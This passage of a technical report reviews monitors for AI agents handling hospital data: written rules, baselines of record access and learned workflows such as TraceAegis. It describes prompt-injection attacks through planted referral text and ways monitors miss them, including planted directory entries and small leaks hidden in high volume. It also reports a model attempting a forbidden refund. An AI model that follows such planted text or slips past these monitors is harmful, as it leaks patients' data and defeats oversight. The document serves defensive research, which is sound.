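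Kahani and colleagues partly checked the definitions by giving GPT-4o mini the text of the GDPR articles and asking it to judge 251 of the violations from all their test cases. Its judgments matched the program's for 88% of these violations, but for only 71% of those involving consent, where it is less clear what the law requires.

In practice, some labels will be wrong. The researchers simulated this by randomly hiding data categories from the monitor. The MedAgent figures below are shares of the attacks that succeeded without a monitor.

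| Categories missed | Consent | Purpose | Extra data | Erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 0% | 2% | 12% |
| 25% | 28% | 0% | 13% | 20% |
| 50% | 42% | 0% | 34% | 48% |

Purpose attacks stayed at 0% only because the test left the purpose labels intact. The extra-data predicate may hold up better at a 10% miss rate because a call with two forbidden categories escapes only if the monitor misses both, which happens 1% of the time when misses are independent. In a separate test, the researchers added wrong categories instead of hiding real ones, and false alarms on harmless MedAgent requests rose to 2%, 16% and 34% at the same three error rates.

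Real errors are unlikely to be random. Software that infers categories from text may miss the same unusual wording every time, such as a drug name that implies a diagnosis, and an attacker could look for such wording. The risk is lower for FHIR reads, where the request specifies the data type, than for free-text notes and outgoing messages, where the monitor has to infer the category from the words.

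### Making the agent choose again

Blocking a call can leave a legitimate task unfinished. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Agent-C, which rejects a call that breaks a rule and has the model propose another. Its rule language has terms such as `Before`, `After` and `Forall`. One rule requires a shop's agent to identify the customer before it opens an order, and to confirm from the shop's database that the order belongs to that customer.

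Agent-C adds the proposed call to the trace and passes the trace and the rules to a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. If no continuation of the trace could satisfy the rules, Agent-C discards the call. When it has access to the model's word probabilities, it can regenerate only the rejected part. With commercial models that do not expose them, it has to prompt the model again. After a set number of failed attempts, it returns an error message.

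The researchers tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, 115 in retail and 50 in airline booking. With Agent-C, conformance with the tool-use policy rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Open-weight models averaged 38% without any guard, 74% with DynaGuard (which uses a language model as judge), 82% with AgentSpec (another rule system), and 100% with Agent-C. Like C-Trace, Agent-C achieves a perfect score by design, because it executes only calls that satisfy its rules.

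Utility, the share of tasks the agent completes while obeying the policy, is the more informative result. Needless refusals would tend to lower it, but it rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 adversarial tasks for each setting. Agent-C allowed no harm in any of them, whereas Sonnet 4.5 without a guard caused harm in more than 20% of the retail tasks. In one benchmark case, Sonnet 4.5 tried to send a refund to the wrong payment account even though its instructions forbade this, which is a reason not to rely on written instructions alone.

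Agent-C assumes nothing else changes the database while it checks a call. Hospital staff edit records all day, so a hospital would need to repeat the check when the call runs or lock the record briefly.

### Rules tested on recorded attacks

C-Trace and Agent-C were tested with rules written for the specific test tasks. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) examined how well general rules would work. The study used MonPoly, an existing program for checking temporal rules, to replay recorded runs from AgentDojo and STAC. AgentDojo is a public test suite of simulated agent tasks with instructions planted in some of the material, and STAC is a set of 483 attacks built from calls that look harmless one at a time. No agent ran during the study, so it shows when a rule would have fired but not how an agent would have reacted.

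Each of the five general rules required approval before one type of risky action: deleting something, disabling a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a setting or device. The rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o (70.1%) and 347 of the STAC attacks (71.8%), but they also flagged 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3%). At that rate, an agent handling 2,000 authorisation requests a day would trigger almost 600 false alarms.

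Missing data explains much of this imprecision. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs recorded an approval, because the simulated user gives one instruction and never speaks again. A rule against sending data without approval therefore flagged every send. An authorisation agent that works through a queue unattended also has no user to give approval, so an approval rule would stop all its requests unless the hospital assigned someone to approve them. Approval rules suit agents that talk with a user. In τ-bench, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded conversations contained the user's explicit permission before the agent made a change.

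Kekatos and colleagues also tested a rule much like the new-address rule. It flagged an email only if the recipient had not appeared earlier in a directory field. Compared with flagging every outgoing message or file, this rule reduced false alarms from 7 to 5 of 46 harmless office runs, but it also reduced detection from 42.5% to 39.2% of successful attacks. Detection was low under both rules because many of the attacks sent nothing out. Across 1,376 harmless runs by a range of models, the narrower rule raised 37 fewer false alarms than the broader one.

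An attacker can also tamper with the history such a rule relies on. When the researchers planted one line that looked like a directory entry for the attacker's address, the rule stopped flagging 201 of the 203 attacks it had caught. They fixed this by trusting an address only if a lookup the agent had actually made returned it. None of the planted lines then worked, and detection and false alarms did not change. The new-address rule above therefore counts only addresses returned by a hospital lookup. It would still fail if an attacker could alter the directory itself.

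### Checking a whole plan

*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's full list of planned calls before the first one runs. Nine rules cover risks such as missing permissions, irreversible actions and outside text that triggers a privileged operation. A second component searches the calls' arguments for passwords, sensitive files and suspicious web addresses, and a small statistical model gives each plan a risk score. Depending on the score and the severity of the findings, NEXUS allows the plan, blocks it, asks a person to confirm it, or returns it to the agent for revision.

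On 128 test plans generated from the same templates as its training data, NEXUS caught 97 of 103 unsafe plans and interrupted 1 of 25 safe ones (4%). The researchers then wrote 200 harder plans without matching them to the vocabulary of the rules. Of the 35 that NEXUS should have allowed, it blocked 3 and sent 13 for confirmation, a false-positive rate of 46%. It also allowed 23 of the 165 plans that needed some intervention. The second test better indicates how well the rules would work on a new hospital's agents, although neither test used real traces.

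NEXUS also tests how much it helps to remember earlier turns. The researchers wrote 95 sessions where harm built up over several turns. In one, the agent reads a sensitive file, summarises it, and then sends the contents to an outside address. When NEXUS judged each turn separately, it missed the critical turn in all 95 sessions. It caught all 95 after the researchers had it track which sensitive items the agent had seen, which permissions it had gathered, how often it had tried something unsafe, and what it had spent. It raised no alarms in 25 harmless sessions. The same team wrote both the sessions and the rules, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than it appears.

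### What rules cost and what they let through

Written rules take very little time to run. C-Trace's predicates took a median of 1.8 microseconds per event, although a production-grade tool for labelling the data would add to that. NEXUS took about 0.2 milliseconds per plan, so even checking each of the authorisation agent's 24,000 daily calls separately would add only about five seconds a day in total. GPT-4o judged the 200 harder plans more accurately than NEXUS, but took about 1.2 seconds for each.

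An alarm from a rule is also easy to explain, because the monitor can report, for example, that step 5 broke the patient rule by requesting chart 4712. If the rule checks only the resulting call, the attacker's wording makes no difference. Hossain and colleagues planted instructions in five styles, from polite requests to urgent orders, and NEXUS stopped all 100 resulting plans without stopping any of 100 harmless counterparts. A simpler version with only the rules did equally well. But the unsafe call was the same whatever the wording, so the test was almost certain to produce this result.

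The main drawback is the work of writing and maintaining the rules. Kamath and colleagues found that leading language models could translate written policies into Agent-C's rule language, and a hospital can learn some rules about the order of calls from its logs. Someone still has to check the resulting rules, because a faulty one may fail without any warning. Kekatos and colleagues originally counted any tool with "ack" (short for "acknowledge") in its name as an approval. This also matched "slack", so 595 calls that added or removed users of the messaging service Slack counted as approvals and suppressed later alarms. Correcting this and a related error raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1%.

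Even a correct rule allows a harmful call that meets its conditions. Suppose the planted line in the referral letter tells the agent to attach all of patient 4711's clinic notes, including the psychiatric ones, to the request for a back scan. The call would pass because the agent is reading the right patient's chart, using a permitted data type and writing to the insurer's known address. The hospital could add a rule against attaching psychiatric notes, but only if it had foreseen the problem and its notes were reliably labeled.

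NEXUS had the same difficulty on AgentHarm, a public benchmark with 176 harmful and 176 harmless tasks that often use the same tools. It flagged 70.5% of the harmful tasks, but its precision of 50.8% implies that it also flagged about 68% of the harmless ones. The two kinds of task differed mostly in the intent expressed in the user's request, and the researchers had not included that text in the plans NEXUS checked.

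## Learning what normal record access and API use look like

When planted text makes the authorisation agent attach all of patient 4711's clinic notes to a back-scan request, the call breaks no written rule. An experienced clerk would still find the request odd, because such requests usually carry two or three notes. A monitor can make the same comparison by using a baseline of normal behaviour and flagging anything far from it. Researchers first developed these methods to catch hospital staff who misuse their access, and most of the evidence is still about people.

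### Catching staff who open charts without a reason

Hospitals give staff broad access because a refusal could delay treatment. Menon, Jiang and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting inappropriate access to electronic health records using collaborative filtering*, describe the usual compromise, in which some staff can open almost any chart and the hospital audits their access afterwards. A security expert has to review each suspicious access, and the harm may already have occurred by then. Many systems also let clinicians open normally restricted charts with an emergency override, but its use is a weak sign of misuse. Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, cite a Norwegian study in which staff had used an override to open about half of 100,000 patient records.

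Looking for a reason behind each access can narrow the search. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) defines an explanation as a path through the hospital's database from the patient to the employee who opened the chart. If Alice has an appointment with Dr Dave, the appointment record connects them and explains why he opened her chart. The general form of this explanation, "the patient had an appointment with this employee", is a template that a database query can apply to every access. Accesses that no template explains are candidates for review.

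The researchers tested templates on a week of logs from the University of Michigan Health System, with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the charts of 124,000 patients.

| Accesses | Reasons the templates could use | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| All | Appointment, visit or document linking patient and employee, or an earlier access by the same employee | 90% |
| First access by an employee to a chart | Appointment, visit or document | 11% |
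| First accesses on day 7 | The same, plus direct links through laboratory, drug and imaging records | 34% |
| First accesses on day 7 | The same, plus longer paths and working groups | 73% |
| All accesses on day 7 | Appointments, visits, documents, earlier accesses and working groups | Over 94% |

The high totals rely heavily on repeat accesses, which made up most of the log. This makes snoopers harder to catch, because a second look at a neighbour's chart would count as explained by the first. Even with 94% of accesses explained, a week of 4.5 million could leave up to 270,000 unexplained.

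Working groups helped because an appointment record usually lists the doctor but not the nurses. Fabbri and LeFevre inferred the groups from shared patients, adapting a method by Chen and Malin. For every chart that two employees have both opened, their similarity score rises by 1/n², where n is the number of employees who opened it. If three people opened one shared chart and two opened another, the pair's score is 1/9 + 1/4, or about 0.36. A clustering program then groups employees who have high scores with each other.

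If the groups are too large, they will explain almost any access. To check for this, the researchers added an equal number of fake accesses that paired users and patients at random. With one choice of group size, about 93% of the explained first accesses were real, but the share fell to 66% when they added the laboratory, drug and imaging records. Random pairs are also an easy test, because a nurse who snoops on a patient in her own ward looks far more like a legitimate user than a randomly paired user does.

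In *Using statistical and machine learning to help institutions detect suspicious access*, Boxwala, Kim and colleagues (2011) used supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples and then scores new accesses. They extracted 26 features from two months of access logs and other hospital data. They concluded that machine learning could help identify inappropriate access, but choosing which accesses to label remained a problem, since a random sample may contain almost no misuse. In a follow-up, *Anomaly and Signature Filtering Improve Classifier Performance For Detection Of Suspicious Access*, Kim, Grillo and colleagues (2011) reported better results after filtering the log for unusual accesses and known patterns of misuse.

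Chen, Nyemba and Malin (2012), in *Detecting Anomalous Insiders in Collaborative Information Systems*, used no labels. Their system finds communities of staff who open the same patients' charts, then looks for users whose access patterns differ from those of similar users. Fabbri and LeFevre had noted that an earlier version evaluates a user's overall behavior, so it is better suited to detecting persistent misuse than a single look at a celebrity's chart by an otherwise well-behaved employee. Chen, Nyemba and colleagues (2012), in *Specializing network analysis to detect anomalous insider actions*, later looked for anomalous actions instead of anomalous users.

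Many of these researchers had real logs, but few could be certain which accesses were bad. Of the 18 studies that Yeng and colleagues reviewed, 15 used real data and three used synthetic, but only eight reported how they had established what counted as normal or bad. Some of the eight relied on comparisons with similar colleagues or past records, which work only if those colleagues behaved properly or the past behaviour was proper.

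### Turning a log into a score

Analysts can rarely learn much from a single log entry, so most methods first combine entries over a period or a task. In their own simulation, Yeng and colleagues reduced 281,886 entries to 25,151 rows, one per employee per day. Each row held features such as the number of reads, different patients, and accesses from outside the hospital network.

For the authorisation agent, useful features include records read per hour, types of data, overlap between the patients it opens and those in its queue, destinations of messages, and the rate of failed calls. The hospital calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each feature over a past period, such as the last 30 days. The standard score of a new value x is its distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations:

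z = (x − μ) / σ

The following figures are invented and describe the day the planted text made the agent attach 26 notes to patient 4711's request instead of the usual two.

| Feature | Usual mean | Standard deviation | This day | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart reads per hour | 500 | 20 | 504 | 0.2 |
| Share of reads that fetch clinic notes | 17% | 1 point | 17% | 0 |
| Patients opened without a queued request | 0 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
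| Messages to new destinations | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Failed calls | 48 | 12 | 108 | 5 |
| Clinic notes attached | 4,000 | 120 | 4,024 | 0.2 |

The attack added 24 notes to a daily total of about 4,000, so its score is a negligible 0.2. The only high score is for failed calls, which an outage at one insurer could have caused. A standard score measures how unusual something is, not whether it is harmful. One score is undefined because the agent has never opened a chart without a queued request, so the standard deviation is zero. A rule, such as the patient rule, works better for a feature that should never vary.

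The attack is obvious when the monitor scores each request separately. If earlier back-scan requests carried an average of 2 notes with a standard deviation of 1, this request, with 26 notes, scores (26 − 2) / 1 = 24. Monitors often use a cut-off of 3. If the values followed a bell curve, about one normal value in 370 would exceed it. Counts such as attached notes often have a longer upper tail, so they would cause more false alarms.

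Standard scores treat each feature separately, so they can miss an unusual combination of ordinary values. An autoencoder can catch some of these. It is a neural network that compresses a list of features into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild the original list. After training on normal records, it rebuilds familiar combinations well and unfamiliar ones badly. The reconstruction error is the sum of the squared differences between the original values xᵢ and the rebuilt values x̂ᵢ:

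R(x) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Suppose the hospital scales three features of each request to run from 0 to 1: notes attached, treatments recorded in the chart, and size of the outgoing form. Patients with long histories tend to have high values for all three. A model that has learned this pattern might reconstruct a request with values (0.8, 0.7, 0.8) as (0.7, 0.7, 0.8), a squared error of 0.01. It might reconstruct a request with many notes but few treatments, (0.8, 0.1, 0.8), as (0.5, 0.4, 0.5), a squared error of 0.3² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.27. A threshold of 0.05 would flag only the second request, even though each of its values is common on its own.

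### An autoencoder tested on synthetic logs

Iqbal, Raoof and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns*, tested a variational autoencoder. This type compresses each record to a range of possible codes, described by means μⱼ and standard deviations σⱼ, and rebuilds the record from a code drawn at random from that range. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve:

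L = R(x) + β · ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1)

The number β sets the weight of the penalty. The researchers chose 2.

All the data were synthetic. The researchers generated 2,000 log entries for 50 fictitious staff. Each entry listed a role, department, time, action and number of records. They made 5% of the entries anomalous by assigning an unusual department or an abnormally high number of records. They then enlarged the set to 10,500 entries, mostly by copying existing entries and shifting the times by up to 10 minutes and the record counts by up to 3. They also created 500 more anomalies, with changed roles or departments, times shifted by up to three hours, and 10 to 50 extra records.

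The test set contained 2,000 entries, 113 of them anomalous. The network caught 106 of these and flagged 9 of the 1,887 normal entries, a false-positive rate of 0.5%. The study compared the network with role-based permissions, Isolation Forest, and a one-class support vector machine. Isolation Forest looks for entries that a few random splits can separate from the rest, and a one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around normal data.

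| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 92% | 94% |
| Isolation Forest | 82% | 80% |
| One-class support vector machine | 78% | 75% |
| Role-based permissions | 60% | 50% |

Some of the paper's figures conflict. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the scores rank anomalies above normal entries, is 0.996 in one place and 0.97 in another. The test set is also larger than the stated 15% of the data.

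A bigger concern is that the test suited the method. Many anomalies involved far more records than usual, and reconstruction error rose strongly with the number of records, so a simple cap on record count might have caught many of them. A snooper who opens one chart in their own department at midday would show neither an unusual department nor a high count. Most entries were also slightly altered copies of others, so a random split would put near-copies of the same event in both the training and test data.

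The threshold also suited the test, in which 5.7% of events were anomalous. Iqbal and colleagues set it at the 95th percentile of training errors, so it flags one in 20 training events by construction. A threshold set the same way for the authorisation agent would flag about 1,200 of the 24,000 daily calls, even on a day with no bad ones.

Another synthetic study reached a nearly opposite result. Hoang (2026), in *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross-Provider Health Data Exchange*, simulated 500 sessions in which several healthcare organisations shared records, 99 of them anomalous. Simple rules caught all 99 with a precision of about 85%, while Isolation Forest raised fewer alarms but missed more anomalies. The rules could use clear signals, such as access outside normal hours by an organisation that did not own the record. In Iqbal and colleagues' data, by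 contrast, role-based permissions performed worst. The ranking of methods evidently depends on how researchers construct the anomalies, so a hospital cannot infer from either study which method will work best on its own logs.

The simulation by Yeng and colleagues added the difficulty of legitimate emergencies. In its first stage, the best-balanced model caught 93% of unusual staff-days, but about a third of the staff-days it flagged were normal. Malicious days were easier to separate, partly because the simulated attacker read more data than staff did and often ignored the usual workflow. Yeng and colleagues warn that real logs are noisier and that models tend to perform worse on them.

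### Why baselines for people fit agents badly

None of these studies tested an AI agent. The way their methods work nevertheless suggests several problems.

People work shifts and belong to departments, so access at 3 a.m. or from another ward can help identify unusual behaviour. The authorisation agent runs all night and serves every department, so the time of its access indicates little and there is no home department to compare its access against.

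The agent could also make it harder to detect snooping by staff. It opens charts all over the hospital, so a network based on shared patients would link it to nearly every employee. If the clustering program treated the agent as a colleague, a snooper's access to a patient's chart might seem explained by her link to the agent, which had handled that patient. A hospital should leave agents out of such networks.

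High, steady volume hides small attacks, as it did in the example's daily totals. Tools that look for automation have a related problem, because speed and regularity can distinguish a bot from a doctor but not a thief's bot from an authorised agent. *From Simulation to Healthcare* (Marcheschi, Pisani and Dalmiani, 2026) describes defences against an attacker who steals a hospital login and uses a bot to copy records. The project's reported false-positive rate of 0.795% and miss rate of 6.4% come from a test on web bots, not on EHR access.

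One agent account may also serve dozens of clerks, so its baseline mixes their activity together, much as a shared login's does. Unless the audit log records which clerk the agent was acting for, a read that is unusual for a clerk who handles only back scans can look normal because a colleague's cancer-drug requests often need the same data.

An agent's behaviour can also change overnight. A new model or a reworded prompt might lead it to make nine chart reads per request instead of six. With a standard deviation of 1, every request would then score 3, and the hospital could face 2,000 alarms that day. Iqbal and colleagues suggest retraining regularly on recent data to keep up with such changes. That suits gradual change in staff habits, but after an agent update, a 30-day window would mix old and new behaviour for a month. Retraining can also make the monitor treat a slowly growing attack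 as normal.

### Baselines for each task and version

A better starting point is to keep a separate baseline for each combination of task type and agent version. The version should cover the model, the prompt and the list of tools, because changing any of them can change the calls the agent makes. Back-scan requests handled by version 7 would then be compared only with each other.

A new version of an agent has no history of record access or API calls, but the hospital can create one before launch by running past requests through it on a test copy of the EHR with outgoing messages switched off. Someone should review how its behavior differs from the old version's, because otherwise a change for the worse would become part of the baseline. This requires the vendor to announce updates in advance.

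Narrow baselines have less data. If the 2,000 daily requests fall into 40 task types, the average type has 50 a day, and rare types may have only a few a month. For rare types, the monitor can use a baseline for a broader group, such as all imaging requests, but it will then raise more false alarms and miss more attacks. Even a well-chosen baseline of counts ignores the order of calls, which can be wrong even when every total is normal.

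The other improvement is to compare each access with the request that started the task. This applies Fabbri and LeFevre's idea to agents, and it should be easier than with staff because the agent's work arrives as recorded tasks. For example, a read of patient 4711's insurance details is explained if the task identifier in the audit entry links it to an authorisation request for that patient. Repeat access should not count as an explanation, because a bad read would then make later reads of the same record look justified.

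The comparison can cover more than which patient a record belongs to. For a back scan, the monitor might accept notes from the past year that concern the back, physiotherapy or pain treatment. If two of the 26 attached notes meet this test, the other 24 need review. The test would also catch an agent that had attached too many notes since its first day, which a historical baseline would miss.

It has limits as well. A psychiatric note might mention a drug that matters for the scan, and poorly labelled notes would be hard to match. And if a forged referral asks for a scan the patient does not need, every read that supports the scan will appear justified.

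### Screening FHIR requests after serving them

Amazon Web Services' *Build intelligent security for healthcare APIs with Amazon Bedrock* describes a design that compares FHIR requests with past behaviour. A gateway receives each request, and a program checks the caller's token and permissions. The FHIR server returns the data before a separate program sends details of the access to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model compares these details with the user's role and history and the sensitivity of the data, then rates the risk as low, medium or high and explains its rating. A high rating triggers an alert that contains a reference number but no patient details.

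The screening adds no delay to clinical work, and requests continue as normal if the analyser fails. A hospital would need a separate warning for missing ratings, because an attacker could otherwise act unnoticed during an outage.

An AWS post gives the example of a doctor who usually opens 5 to 15 records during working hours but downloads 500 at 3 a.m. It also suggests three trials: a large night-time download, a small daytime request, and a billing user who asks for laboratory results. The post gives the expected ratings for the first two, but reports no recall or false-positive rate. AWS calls the design a proof of concept, and the trials would show only that it responds to obvious cases.

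The design partly suits AI agents because it can keep a baseline for each application as well as each user, and a hospital can give the model extra context, such as on-call schedules. A hospital could add the task type, agent version and original request in the same way. Sending the request as fixed fields, such as patient number and type of scan, would be safer because free text from a referral letter could contain instructions planted for the screening model.

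For privacy, the design replaces each network address with "internal" or "external" before the data reaches the model, which would remove useful information here. The authorisation agent normally calls from a known machine, so a call from another address in the hospital could mean that its token has been stolen. An ordinary program could check the address without sending it to the model.

AWS estimates that the model would cost tens of dollars a month for 100,000 calls. The authorisation agent makes about 720,000 calls a month, so screening all of them might cost hundreds of dollars. Because the check runs after the server has responded, it could not prevent the 500-record download. It could still limit a slower leak, such as one extra chart per request, if someone acted on the first alert.

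## Detecting departures from the usual workflow

Suppose planted text makes the authorisation agent send a form before looking up the insurer's rules, so the insurer receives more of the patient's chart than it asked for. In another task, the agent attaches a report on the patient's breast scan to a request for a back scan. In both tasks, the agent makes the usual number of calls, all permitted and about the right patient, so a baseline of call counts would miss both problems. In the first task, the calls are in the wrong order, and in the second, the attached report is unrelated to the requested scan.

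A hospital could write a temporal rule to catch either mistake, but only if someone had foreseen it. Alternatively, a monitor can learn from past traces which calls follow which and which arguments appear together.

### Learning a workflow from past traces

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor of this kind and tests it on a simulated clinic-triage agent. A patient describes symptoms, and the agent returns instructions for visiting the right departments. The agent first calls `GetSymptomKeywords`, which lists the symptom terms the system accepts. It then passes the relevant terms to `RecommendOffices`, which names one or more of 18 departments. Finally, it calls `GetVisitChecklist` on each recommended department's server. The monitor needs only the tool names, arguments, results and order of the calls. An MCP gateway can record all of these, so a hospital could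 monitor a vendor's agent without seeing its prompts or reasoning.

TraceAegis first sorts the tools into levels. Each tool's provisional level is its earliest position in any past trace. `GetSymptomKeywords` comes first, so it goes on level 1, and `RecommendOffices` goes on level 2. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress, the agent might fetch the orthopaedics and psychiatry checklists in either order. Each checklist comes third in some trace, so both go on level 3, where order does not matter. Whenever a tool moves up a level, TraceAegis rechecks every trace that contains it, and it repeats this until no level changes.

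It then splits each trace into units with one tool from each level. The trace for the patient with ankle pain and distress becomes two units, one ending in orthopaedics and one in psychiatry. Splitting reduces what the monitor has to learn. An agent can visit two of 18 departments in 18 × 17 = 306 different orders, but these contain only 18 distinct units.

Next, a language model infers the conditions under which the agent followed each unit. One trace might yield "knee pain leads to orthopaedics" and another "arm pain leads to orthopaedics". The model merges these into a rule that accepts either symptom. It also drops conditions that appear in few traces.

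TraceAegis splits a new trace into units and checks whether each one appeared in earlier traces. If any unit is new, TraceAegis flags the trace. Otherwise, a language model compares the conditions in each unit with the learned rule.

| Patient's complaint | Agent's calls | Order | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle pain and distress | Keywords, recommendation, orthopaedics, psychiatry | Pass | Pass |
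| Ankle pain | Orthopaedics, keywords, recommendation | **Fail** | Not checked |
| Foot pain | Keywords, recommendation, ear, nose and throat | Pass | **Fail** |

In the second trace, the agent fetches a checklist before looking up any symptoms, so it goes from level 3 back to level 1 and matches no known unit. The third trace follows a familiar order, but foot pain is not among the conditions that led past patients to the ear, nose and throat department.

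The meaning check is lenient, to allow for differences in wording. Two sets of conditions match if they share one similar item, such as "chest pain" and "chest discomfort", and extra items do not count against the trace. An attacker might therefore pass the check by including one expected symptom among several false ones.

Splitting also discards counts. If the authorisation agent attached 26 notes to a request, TraceAegis would process 26 units with a familiar order. The meaning check might catch a psychiatric note attached to a back-scan request, but TraceAegis would not detect that 26 notes are too many, so a hospital would still need the per-request baseline of counts.

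A single unusual trace can also disrupt the levels permanently, because the published algorithm can move a tool up but never down. Suppose the triage agent had returned to `GetSymptomKeywords` after fetching a checklist in one past trace. If followed literally, the algorithm would put every tool in that trace on level 1 and stop checking their order, and no number of later normal traces would restore the check. An authorisation agent that occasionally rereads the chart after looking up the insurer's rules would cause the same problem. Someone should therefore check the past traces for such loops before training.

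### What the TraceAegis test implies about false alarms

Liu and colleagues generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces for the triage agent. In 150 of the abnormal traces, the agent took an unfamiliar path because a user asked for something outside its job, such as a search for sensitive files, or because a tool returned planted instructions. In the other 150, the agent took a familiar path but chose the wrong department, such as psychiatry for back pain.

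The study tried five language models, first as judges of whole traces and then as part of TraceAegis. It summarised each result with F1, which combines precision P and recall R and is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The last column below does not appear in the paper. It follows from the published figures.

| Model | F1 alone | F1 with TraceAegis | Recall with TraceAegis | Implied false-positive rate with TraceAegis |
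|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.67 | 0.81 | 93% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.67 | 0.90 | 94% | 16% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.84 | 0.94 | 97% | 9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.95 | 97% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 96% | 3% |

Neither the main text nor the appendix states how many normal traces were in the test set, but accuracy A, the share of all traces judged correctly, makes it possible to work this out. Let q be the share of test traces that are abnormal. Missed anomalies make up q(1 − R) of the test set, and false alarms make up qR(1 − P)/P. Together they account for all the errors:

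1 − A = q [ (1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P ]

For DeepSeek-V3, P is 0.967, R is 0.963 and A is 0.965. The equation becomes 0.035 = q × 0.070, so q is about 0.5. The test set therefore probably contained all 300 abnormal traces and 300 normal ones, with the other 1,000 normal traces used for training. DeepSeek-V3 caught 289 anomalies. Its precision of 0.967 means it flagged about 299 traces in total, so about 10 of the 300 normal traces (3.3%) were false alarms. GPT-OSS-120B caught 291 anomalies and raised about 23 false alarms (7.7%).

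GPT-OSS-120B alone caught 233 anomalies and raised about 6 false alarms. With this model, TraceAegis caught 58 more anomalies but raised about 17 more false alarms, a tradeoff that the F1 score does not show. With DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis caught more anomalies and raised fewer false alarms than the model alone. A hospital's results could depend heavily on which model it chose. Half the test traces were abnormal, a far higher share than a hospital should expect.

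In an ablation, which removes parts of a system to see how much each contributes, removing the levels lowered F1 the most, to 0.50 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.76 for DeepSeek-V3. Each model scored higher alone. Whole traces produced muddled rules, including one that mixed gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology visits. Removing the learned conditions lowered F1 less, to 0.89 and 0.91.

The triage test was probably easier than real use. The agent followed a fixed workflow, and many of the wrong departments were obviously wrong. Normal traces averaged 4.7 calls, compared with 3.4 for unfamiliar paths and 6.6 for wrong departments, so trace length alone could have been enough to detect some anomalies. Subtler mismatches were harder to detect in a second scenario, where an agent files purchase requests for a car manufacturer. With TraceAegis, all five models caught every unfamiliar path in that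 scenario, but each caught between 64 and 130 of the 150 requests that took a familiar path to the wrong division.

Liu and colleagues also ran an exercise at a technology company, on a working agent that searches code for security flaws. In one attack, a planted configuration file made the agent write its report before verifying its findings. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 planted sequence anomalies, a recall of 94%, which Liu and colleagues call accuracy. They don't report a matching count of false alarms on the company's normal traces.

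### Whether order or content gives an attack away

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how much the order of an agent's steps matters. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) first tested a method that ignores order. It converted each step to a list of numbers representing its meaning, averaged these lists over the trace, and looked for outliers. The best F1 was 0.69, because one odd step barely changes the average. Advani then trained a small neural network to match each trace to its task and to reconstruct the steps in order. On validation data, F1 was 0.82 with matching alone, 0.75 with reconstruction alone, and 0.92 with both.

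The network took 32 milliseconds per trace on a graphics processor. Language models used as judges took more than 550 milliseconds, but the best of them scored slightly higher. F1 fell from 0.96 on traces of two to five steps to 0.87 on traces of 11 or more, a range that would include the authorisation agent's twelve calls. GPT-5 created the anomalies by inserting one to three out-of-place steps, such as closing a music app in the middle of a music search, and a careful attacker would be less conspicuous.

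In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) got the best results from XGBoost, a method based on decision trees that did not use the order of tool calls. The main data set contained 605 normal MCP sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had altered the arguments of tool calls, their results, or both. The study measured the area under the ROC curve, for which guessing gives 0.5. A detector given tool names, response lengths and a numerical fingerprint of the arguments scored 0.64. Detectors that used the text of the arguments and results scored about 0.9, and XGBoost reached 0.975. It caught 93% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 7%.

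These results are compatible because Zavrak's attacks mostly changed the content of calls, while Advani's anomalies added steps that did not belong. Zavrak's detectors were also trained on labelled attacks, unlike Advani's averaging methods. A hospital that expects both kinds of attack needs to check the order of steps and the content of calls. Checking content requires giving the monitor patient data, which the hospital must then protect.

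One of Zavrak's neural networks caught just 37% of the 57 sessions in which an attacker had changed only the arguments. Replacing one identifier with another barely changes the representation of the text. The written patient rule is far more reliable for patient numbers because it compares them exactly.

Zavrak also found a flaw that could inflate other published results. When the same tasks appeared in both the training and test data, the detector without text scored 0.90 instead of 0.64, because it had learned which tools went with which task. Anyone judging a monitor should check whether it was tested on new tasks. All the attacked sessions came from one agent model and the normal ones from eight, so even the better figures may come partly from detectors recognizing that model's style. The detectors also need the complete session, so they could not block a call.

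Other researchers have trained small language models to judge traces. *TrajAD* (2026) presents a version of Qwen3-4B that identifies the faulty step as well as the faulty trace, so an agent could return to that step instead of starting again. General-purpose models struggled with this task. In *OpenClawBench* (2026), a trained 12-billion-parameter model outperformed GPT-5.4 on 2,646 test traces, regardless of which agent model had produced them. The trained model checks for faults in how an agent works, such as ignoring an error, and gives one label for the whole trace. Such faults could lead to improper data access, but a model that can detect them can't necessarily detect an attack.

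### Scoring surprise in audit logs

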